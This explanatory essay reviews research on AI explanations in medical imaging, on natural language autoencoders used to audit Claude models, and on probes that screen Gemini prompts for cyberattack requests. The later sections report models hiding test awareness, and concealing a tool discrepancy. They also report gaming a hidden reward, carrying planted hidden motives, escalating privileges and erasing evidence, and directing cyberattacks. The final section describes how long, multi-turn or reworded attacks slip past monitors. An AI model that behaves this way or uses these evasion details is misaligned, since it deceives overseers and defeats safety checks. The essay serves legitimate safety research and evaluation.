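AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which physicians were more accurate when advice came with an explanation. Persuasion alone could produce such a gain. If a model is right a fraction c of the time and an explanation makes doctors 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, accuracy changes by (2c − 1) × 5 points. With a model that is right 80% of the time, that is a gain of 3 points, even though the doctors are no better at spotting mistakes. To show that an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers have to include wrong advice and score those cases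 separately.

Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the model's mistakes. Two of the six had good results, two had bad results, one had mixed results and one showed no effect. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported an increase.

The review also attributes better decisions to explanations in 23 of 34 studies, but this count is too high. It includes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. When the heat maps led surgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were wrong.

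Jin and colleagues could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction because they showed the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also presents them in stages for this reason. Without such a step, or a group that sees only the prediction, a study mostly measures the effect of the AI's prediction, not of the explanation.

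### Later trials and a meta-analysis

The broadest estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from many fields. People who received predictions with explanations outperformed people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who saw only the predictions by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of scores on a task is 10 percentage points, the gain over predictions alone is about 0.9 points.

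Even this may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero in those with a low risk. Because the weaker studies reported larger effects, the low-risk figure is more credible.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran skin diagnosis experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, and found a similar result for doctors but a more worrying one for lay people. Participants could see the prediction with the model's confidence, similar images, a heat map, or a plain-language explanation from a large language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). According to Digital Health Insights, clinicians improved by 25.8% with the basic prediction and by 17.7% with the written explanation,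 a difference that could be due to chance. They were also far better than lay people at resisting explanations that clashed with their own judgement. In an interview for MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

Over-reliance on wrong advice, often called automation bias, is still the main problem, and better heat maps may not solve it. Ud Din and colleagues discuss a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical scores, did not make the radiologists less reliant on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so faulty heat-map software can't explain the result. In another study, Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eyes and found that the physicians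 paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The Michigan team's follow-up with 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested hiding bad advice instead of explaining it. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. No hospital could build a filter this accurate, because it would need to know the correct diagnoses in advance. Instead of each withheld prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

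On the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI (95% interval 47 to 75) and 50% when they saw the wrong predictions (36 to 65). The intervals are wide, but the drop was statistically clear in an analysis that accounted for differences between patients and clinicians. With the wrong predictions hidden, accuracy was 55% (40 to 69), which is compatible with either full recovery or a lasting loss.

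However, the kind of error changed. Unnecessary treatment fell back to its original level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed it, compared with 31% without AI. When the model gave no output, they seem to have taken this as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it was not. It is less surprising that clinicians misread heat maps if they also misread a plain sentence they have just acknowledged.

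### Where explanations helped

The strongest argument for showing explanations to doctors comes from formats they can check. Suppose a model's explanation for a melanoma warning is that the mole has an irregular border. A dermatologist can check the border within seconds. If the explanation is a highlighted patch on the image, she has to guess what the model responded to and then examine the mole as if she had no help.

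Some evidence supports giving doctors explanations based on clinical concepts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists who received text and marked regions along with the diagnosis reported more trust and confidence than with ordinary AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later eye-tracking experiment, also found that accuracy improved. Two prostate MRI studies allow a rough comparison between heat maps and concept-based explanations. In one, ten radiologists rated heat-map methods poorly, chiefly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts.

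Similar past cases and contrasting arguments may also help, because they make the doctor compare alternatives. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 readers similar cases instead of an overlay, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another experiment, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against each diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the model. Only these two of the six safety tests had good results, and both come from the same research group.

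Explanations can help a reader even when the model's prediction is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people read radiology reports with a model's help. In some cases, the reader's first answer and the model's prediction were both wrong, but the reader switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation. The failure in the JAMA experiment is therefore not universal.

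Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The strongest study they cite in favour of counterfactual explanations, in this case altered images, had 118 participants, but they were not required to have medical expertise, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. By contrast, in a study of six clinicians, scores for clinical attributes and comparisons with typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Haag found no significant difference between explanation types across fields, though he excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, a design common in medical imaging. For now, explanations that clinicians can check are the most promising option, and heat maps are a poor default.

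### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes let researchers control when the model is wrong, which they could not ethically do with real patients. This also makes the model's errors more common than they would be in practice. In the follow-up, half of the cases shown with AI predictions included at least one that the filter flagged as harmful. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to bad advice, but not how much harm a model would do at its normal error rate.

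The clinicians also worked in an artificial setting, going through nine anonymous cases online in about 20 minutes for a $50 gift card. On a ward they would have felt more pressure to be right, which might have made them check the model more carefully, or follow it more readily when short of time. They could also have examined the patient again, ordered another test or asked a real colleague.

Prior experience with decision-support software might also affect the results. When the follow-up study hid the wrong predictions, clinicians who had used such software before regained all of their lost accuracy, while the others regained only a quarter. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so practice with AI may not explain the difference.

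Only four of the 51 imaging studies took place in clinical care or something close to it, and the two most relevant to diagnosis had conflicting results. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received predictions and heat maps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia. In the other study, doctors at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with a model that analysed ultrasound video in real time and came with explanations. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learn when to trust a model, and there is hardly any evidence on whether explanations affect patient outcomes.

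## Reading Claude's activations as text before release

Before Anthropic releases a new Claude model, its researchers audit it for unwanted behaviour and try to find out where that behaviour came from. Like the doctors, they have to judge whether an explanation is right, but they have more ways to check. They can search the training data, alter the model's activations and rerun the model as often as they like. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the method and the audit in May 2026.

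### From numbers to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target is the model under audit, which the researchers leave unchanged. The verbaliser receives one activation from the target and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

A language model normally turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers before its first layer. The verbaliser's prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains one placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation, which comes from one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to that depth, and a learned formula converts its numbers at the last token into the reconstructed activation.

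An ordinary copy of Claude writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. To give training a warm start, the researchers cut passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary listing the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then train the verbaliser to produce this summary from the target's activation at the same point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 has only the passage to work from, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

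After the warm start, the researchers drop the summaries and train both models to reduce the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from that text. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two activations. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstruction were 0.8 and 0.6, the loss would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

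The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser has no correct text to copy, so it learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the version for open models, it writes several texts for the same activation. A text that leads to a loss of 0.08 gets a reward of −0.08, and training makes higher-reward texts more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from how it wrote after the warm start.

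The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Guessing the mean activation every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the mean in the example were (0.2, 0.4), its squared distance from the activation would be 0.32, and the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, so the text still misses 20 to 40% of the variation.

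The two models are rewarded only for reconstruction, so they could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. To test the finished tool for such a code, the researchers paraphrased its texts, reordered them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser could also earn the reward by copying its input. It sometimes quotes a sentence, but its texts are limited to about 500 tokens, and the training passages are longer.

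### Russian replies and an ignored result

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The verbaliser's texts referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, so vodka did not seem to be the cue. The researchers then counted the languages named in the texts for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The texts named the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

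The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Such pairs would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs. This is the most convincing of the audit's findings because the texts led to evidence outside the model that the researchers could check. Proving that the pairs caused the language switching would still require removing them and retraining the model.

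In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to run code for the answer. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different answer. According to the verbaliser's texts, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that answer afterwards.

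To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly the components found by a sparse autoencoder push a model towards a particular output. A component for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" component from the tool's result, which supports the account that the model had precomputed its answer. The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. From this position, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test that conclusion.

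A more direct check is to edit a text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers run the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and use the difference between the results as a steering vector. In one test prompt, the user asked for an odd number but the system instructions revealed a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for a single token of the prompt and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

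This is good evidence that the text captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the texts for a half-finished couplet, and the model's rhyme changed to match only about half the time.

### Suspicion that the model doesn't voice

An audit is only informative if the model behaves in tests roughly as it would in real use. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and when researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

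Auditors can check a model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may represent its situation as a test without writing anything about it. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test. The text that the verbaliser produced from the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

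To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a text for each token and had a grading model look for references to a test. They counted a response as aware if at least one of its texts contained such a reference. Two researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

Of 16 evaluations, 10 had awareness rates above 5%, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from users who agreed to share them.

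With 50 texts per response, a grader that wrongly flagged one text in a thousand would flag about 5% of responses with no real sign of awareness. The low rate on real conversations shows that the grader makes such errors much less often there, though it may make more on prompts that resemble tests. The flagged texts also vary in seriousness. One described a programming task as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, which is much less serious than suspecting manipulation.

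Nobody can look up whether the model believed it was in a test. The researchers instead made three comparisons in which that belief ought to differ:

- Tests produced higher awareness rates than real use.
- Adding a steering vector for test awareness raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within chance.

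Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure can be used to compare tests but not to give the probability that a model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail scenario, the measure fell below the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. The random tokens mostly missed the sentence voicing it, and the texts for neighbouring tokens showed no sign of suspicion.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers object that the question invites the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and that a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to want another method, but they don't show that the autoencoder works better. A probe might also work, with much less computation.

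It is also unclear how much unvoiced suspicion changes behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Covert rule-breaking increased when the researchers removed remarks about tests from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a more recent study in which the models most prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Auditors can therefore treat a high awareness rate as a sign that a test may be unrepresentative, but they can't tell from the rate whether the test makes the model look too good or too bad. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production.

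The problem is probably growing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

### Looking for a planted motive

In a real audit, nobody has a complete list of the model's hidden behaviours, so researchers can't tell what the audit missed. To measure how well auditing works, they deliberately give a model a hidden motive and check whether an auditor finds it.

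Anthropic planted one in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Training included documents about an invented Oxford paper on reward models, the models that score answers during training. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and conceal its reasons. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to Haiku and use tools. The auditor succeeded if its report established that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

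Without access to the training data, the auditor found the model's motive 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed components for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that linked them. If runs were independent, an auditor with a 12% success rate would have a 72% chance of finding the motive at least once in ten runs, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate, though someone would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

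The size of this advantage depends on the set-up. When the auditor could search the early training documents, it often found the invented paper almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the auditor identified. The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the motive. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed individual biases but not the motive, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick.

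The researchers also adapted an existing grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was sensible because the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the planted model, so it had also learned the content of the invented paper. When it writes about biases in reward models, the text may come from the activation or from what the verbaliser itself learned. An auditor who only wants a lead can mostly ignore this ambiguity, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote the text as evidence of what the target was computing at that moment.

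A single planted motive is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behaviour in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and then trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

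| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to the target's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these techniques, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

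The three best tools needed no access to activations. Tools that did use activations helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Most of the gains from tools without access to activations also came from models trained on documents.

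AuditBench appeared three months before Anthropic's paper and does not include natural language autoencoders. The most similar tools it tests are activation oracles, models that answer questions about an activation, and they beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Anthropic's Haiku had learned its motive partly from documents, so it resembles the models on which AuditBench found such tools most useful. The gain from under 3% to 12–15% may therefore be larger than it would be on other models. A natural next experiment is to compare the autoencoder with the helper-model tools on all 56 AuditBench models.

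Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without helping the agent. Some agents rarely used the tool, some couldn't separate its useful output from noise, and some had the evidence but never formed the right hypothesis. Testing whether the verbaliser's texts contain the answer can therefore overstate how useful they are in an audit.

Ways to read activations that need no extra training may work as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that one such method, reading individual neurons, also helps an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

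### True themes and invented details

The verbaliser's texts often include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it wrongly described the passage as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. For the couplet about the rabbit, it quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to extract and check the claims about the input in many of the verbaliser's texts. They found false claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

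Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about specific details, and most of the false claims were at least related to the passage. The training reward probably explains part of this. If an activation mainly represents "Korean court history", a text that names the wrong chronicle still helps the reconstructor get close to the original activation, while a text about tax law doesn't. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, the loss rose most for true claims, and more for related false claims than for unrelated ones. These differences are too noisy to show whether any one claim is true.

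Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. Claims that recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's auditors give them more weight. But neighbouring activations have much in common, and the verbaliser could make the same mistake about all of them, so repetitions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations.

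Some critics think the goal of reconstruction is itself the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, just as "the guest drinking wine" can identify the right man at a party even if his glass holds grape juice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

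*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supports the critics with experiments on the small open model Qwen3-8B, which show that better reconstruction can make the tool less useful past a certain point. Every test of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a passage's author had lived.

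They also found a partial remedy for invented details. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had a judging model reward true claims about the input and penalise false ones. The texts became much more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied this reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges faithfulness one claim at a time, so that a good reconstruction isn't taken as proof that the whole text is faithful.

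### Claims about beliefs

These corrections work for claims about the input because someone can compare the text with the passage. No such record exists of what a model believes or intends, and the error rate for claims about the input may not apply to claims about beliefs and intentions. But auditors need the tool most for claims about beliefs and intentions, since they can read the input themselves.

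The verbaliser is also a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains. For example, the target's activation in the blackmail scenario might represent only an implausible story about an engineer and an affair, and the verbaliser might add a suspicion that the scenario is a test because that would be a natural reaction to such a story. The warm start may encourage this, since its summaries were Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

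The three comparisons don't exclude this possibility. A more realistic prompt makes the story more plausible, so a verbaliser that merely reacted to implausible stories would also mention tests less often. Steering is better evidence, because the prompt stays the same while the activations change. But the researchers made the steering vector from prompts that told the model it was in a test. The result therefore shows that the verbaliser can detect that idea when researchers add it to the activations. It is harder to establish whether the idea amounts to a belief when it arises on its own.

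Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which the researchers do know something about the model. In one, Qwen3-8B had to report a writer's age group, historical period or native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the verbaliser's texts than from the writing itself. The autoencoder evidently recovered information from Qwen's activations that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the writing, so for some purposes an auditor may only need a stronger model to read the text.

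Another test was whether the verbaliser's texts could reveal why a model had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen multiple-choice questions, the last of which had a wrong option marked as correct. They then removed the mark and asked again to establish whether it had caused the wrong answer. The texts got no better at revealing this after the first 100 rounds, and none of the improvements to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activation may not contain that information. Rerunning the model with a different prompt is still a more reliable way to find out what caused its behaviour.

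### From audits to monitors

Anthropic has continued to use the tool. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself higher privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The verbaliser's texts described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Opus 4.8, researchers found verbaliser texts about a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

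In his December 2026 update, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research into how models think and generalise. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

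The known weaknesses of natural language autoencoders make that caution understandable. In an audit, a researcher can confirm a true lead in the training data and loses only some time on a false one. But a monitor has to flag a live conversation, often before anyone can run a second test. It may flag a harmless conversation because the explanation includes a made-up motive, or miss a harmful one because the suspicious idea appears at only a few tokens.

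The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for much longer transcripts and infeasible for every token of a training run. A monitor could read a sample of tokens, as the test-awareness measure does, but it would miss what happens in between.

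Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and converting the average into text. This worked well when Qwen invented a record to cover for a broken tool, because signs of the invention ran through the whole made-up passage. It worked badly for a secret word the model was hiding, because signs of the word appeared mainly at the start of the reply and faded from the average as the stretch grew longer. A monitor would therefore need different settings for different kinds of misbehaviour, and its operators can't know in advance which kind to expect.

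Probes take much less compute than a natural language autoencoder, so they are better suited to screening all traffic for known kinds of misuse. But the autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to look for. It may still miss some of what a model's activations contain, because the model may be unable to put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't describe, though other tools might detect it.

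## Screening prompts to Gemini for cyber misuse

Google runs probes on the public versions of Gemini to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. This screening is constant, and a natural language autoencoder would be too slow to do it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how a team at Google DeepMind developed the probes.

Cyberattacks are hard to screen for because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student may want to know how hackers got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and a developer may ask Gemini to look for security holes in her own code. Google trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too easy to get around. Checking each prompt with a second language model as capable as Gemini might double the cost of answering, while a probe adds almost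 nothing.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 labelled prompts, using activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design, a linear probe, scores each token and averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation. To compute w·xⱼ, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The probe then adds a learned constant, converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that value is above a threshold.

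Averaging scores across tokens can make a harmful request hard to detect in a long prompt. If a prompt contains 990 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each and 10 tokens of an attack request that score +5 each, the average is −0.94, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. If only 10 harmless tokens surrounded the same request, the average would be +2.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, because the maximum stays at +5 however much code surrounds the request. But a single odd token in a harmless prompt can also score +5. If one harmless token in 100,000 does so, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts will contain such a token, as will practically every harmless million-token prompt. Gemini accepts prompts of about that length, and programmers send them when they paste in whole codebases.

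A compromise is to average every window of 10 consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The request for an attack still scores +5 because it fills a whole window. A lone odd token among nine ordinary ones now scores only (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests also learns which tokens deserve attention. It passes each activation through a small network and computes both a score vⱼ and a weight αⱼ for the token. The value of the window ending at token t is

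v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where both sums run over the 10 tokens in the window. The probe takes the highest value over all windows. A lone odd token can still dominate its window if it has a large weight, so some false alarms remain.

A probe that weights tokens but doesn't use windows can still miss an attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token of the harmful request gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the 1,000-token prompt, the weighted average is then about +2, and the probe catches the attack. In a million-token prompt, the ordinary tokens outweigh the request by a thousand to one, and the average falls to −0.99.

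Training a weighted probe on long prompts worked about as well as the windowed probe, but it was 22 times as expensive because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the machines' memory. The windowed probe needs only short training prompts. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at designs based on maxima without any hint from the team.

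### Errors on unfamiliar prompts

The tests included several kinds of prompt that were rare or absent in training. Long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In multi-turn attacks, the user starts with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious over several messages, and the training data had only 41 of these. For another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded known attacks. The researchers compared their probes with three Gemini models that they had instructed to judge whether a prompt was an attack. All figures are percentages:

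| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, reworded attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Weighted probe, average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Weighted probe, maximum | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 21.93 |
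| Weighted probe, windows (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

Windows almost completely solve the problem of prompt length. They help much less with unfamiliar wording, where the selected probe misses 42.5% of attacks and the simple average misses 47.6%. The maximum catches nearly all attacks, but it also flags 44% of long harmless prompts, too many for any company to tolerate.

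Language models also miss many attacks when the prompts are unfamiliar. Flash-Lite misses more than half of the long attacks, and even Flash misses a fifth of the reworded ones. Pro is larger than Flash but misses more attacks of every kind in the table, partly because it flags fewer prompts overall.

The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is reasonable when nearly all prompts are harmless, but a system can miss two-fifths of the reworded attacks and still have a weighted error of 2.64%. False alarms on legitimate security questions count for less than missed attacks. The selected probe flags 6.7% of the short questions, and Flash flags 14.1%. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their present weight, but they raised it after seeing very high miss rates.

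The team would have chosen the wrong probe if it had relied on a more conventional test. The weighted average was among the best designs on public classification tasks, where the training and test examples came from the same source, but it misses 88% of long attacks on Gemini.

### Calling in a language model

Since the probe and the language models make different mistakes, Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade. If s is the probe's score, the cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

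- If s ≤ τ₁, it lets the prompt through.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, it sends the prompt to a language model, which decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, it flags the prompt without consulting the language model.

To find good thresholds, the researchers start by supposing that the language model judges every prompt. They then move prompts to the probe from the least and most suspicious ends of its ranking, always choosing the end that adds less error per language model call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

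The best cascade with Flash as its second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that 8% of prompts go to Flash and in another that about 3% do. The lower figure fits the cost better, since sending 8% of similar prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. Sending Flash a larger share than this made the results worse. Using Pro as the second stage cost more than using Flash and did not reduce errors further.

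The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Kramár and colleagues write that their best probe outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors. It is fairer to say, as they do in similar words elsewhere, that the probe performs comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. Training a probe starts from random numbers, so the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their 95% intervals for probes show how much the result might change with another 100 attempts. The intervals don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, such as only 320 multi-turn attacks, so the true uncertainty is greater. The researchers also used the test data to choose the cascade's best operating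 point, which makes its results look slightly better than they should.

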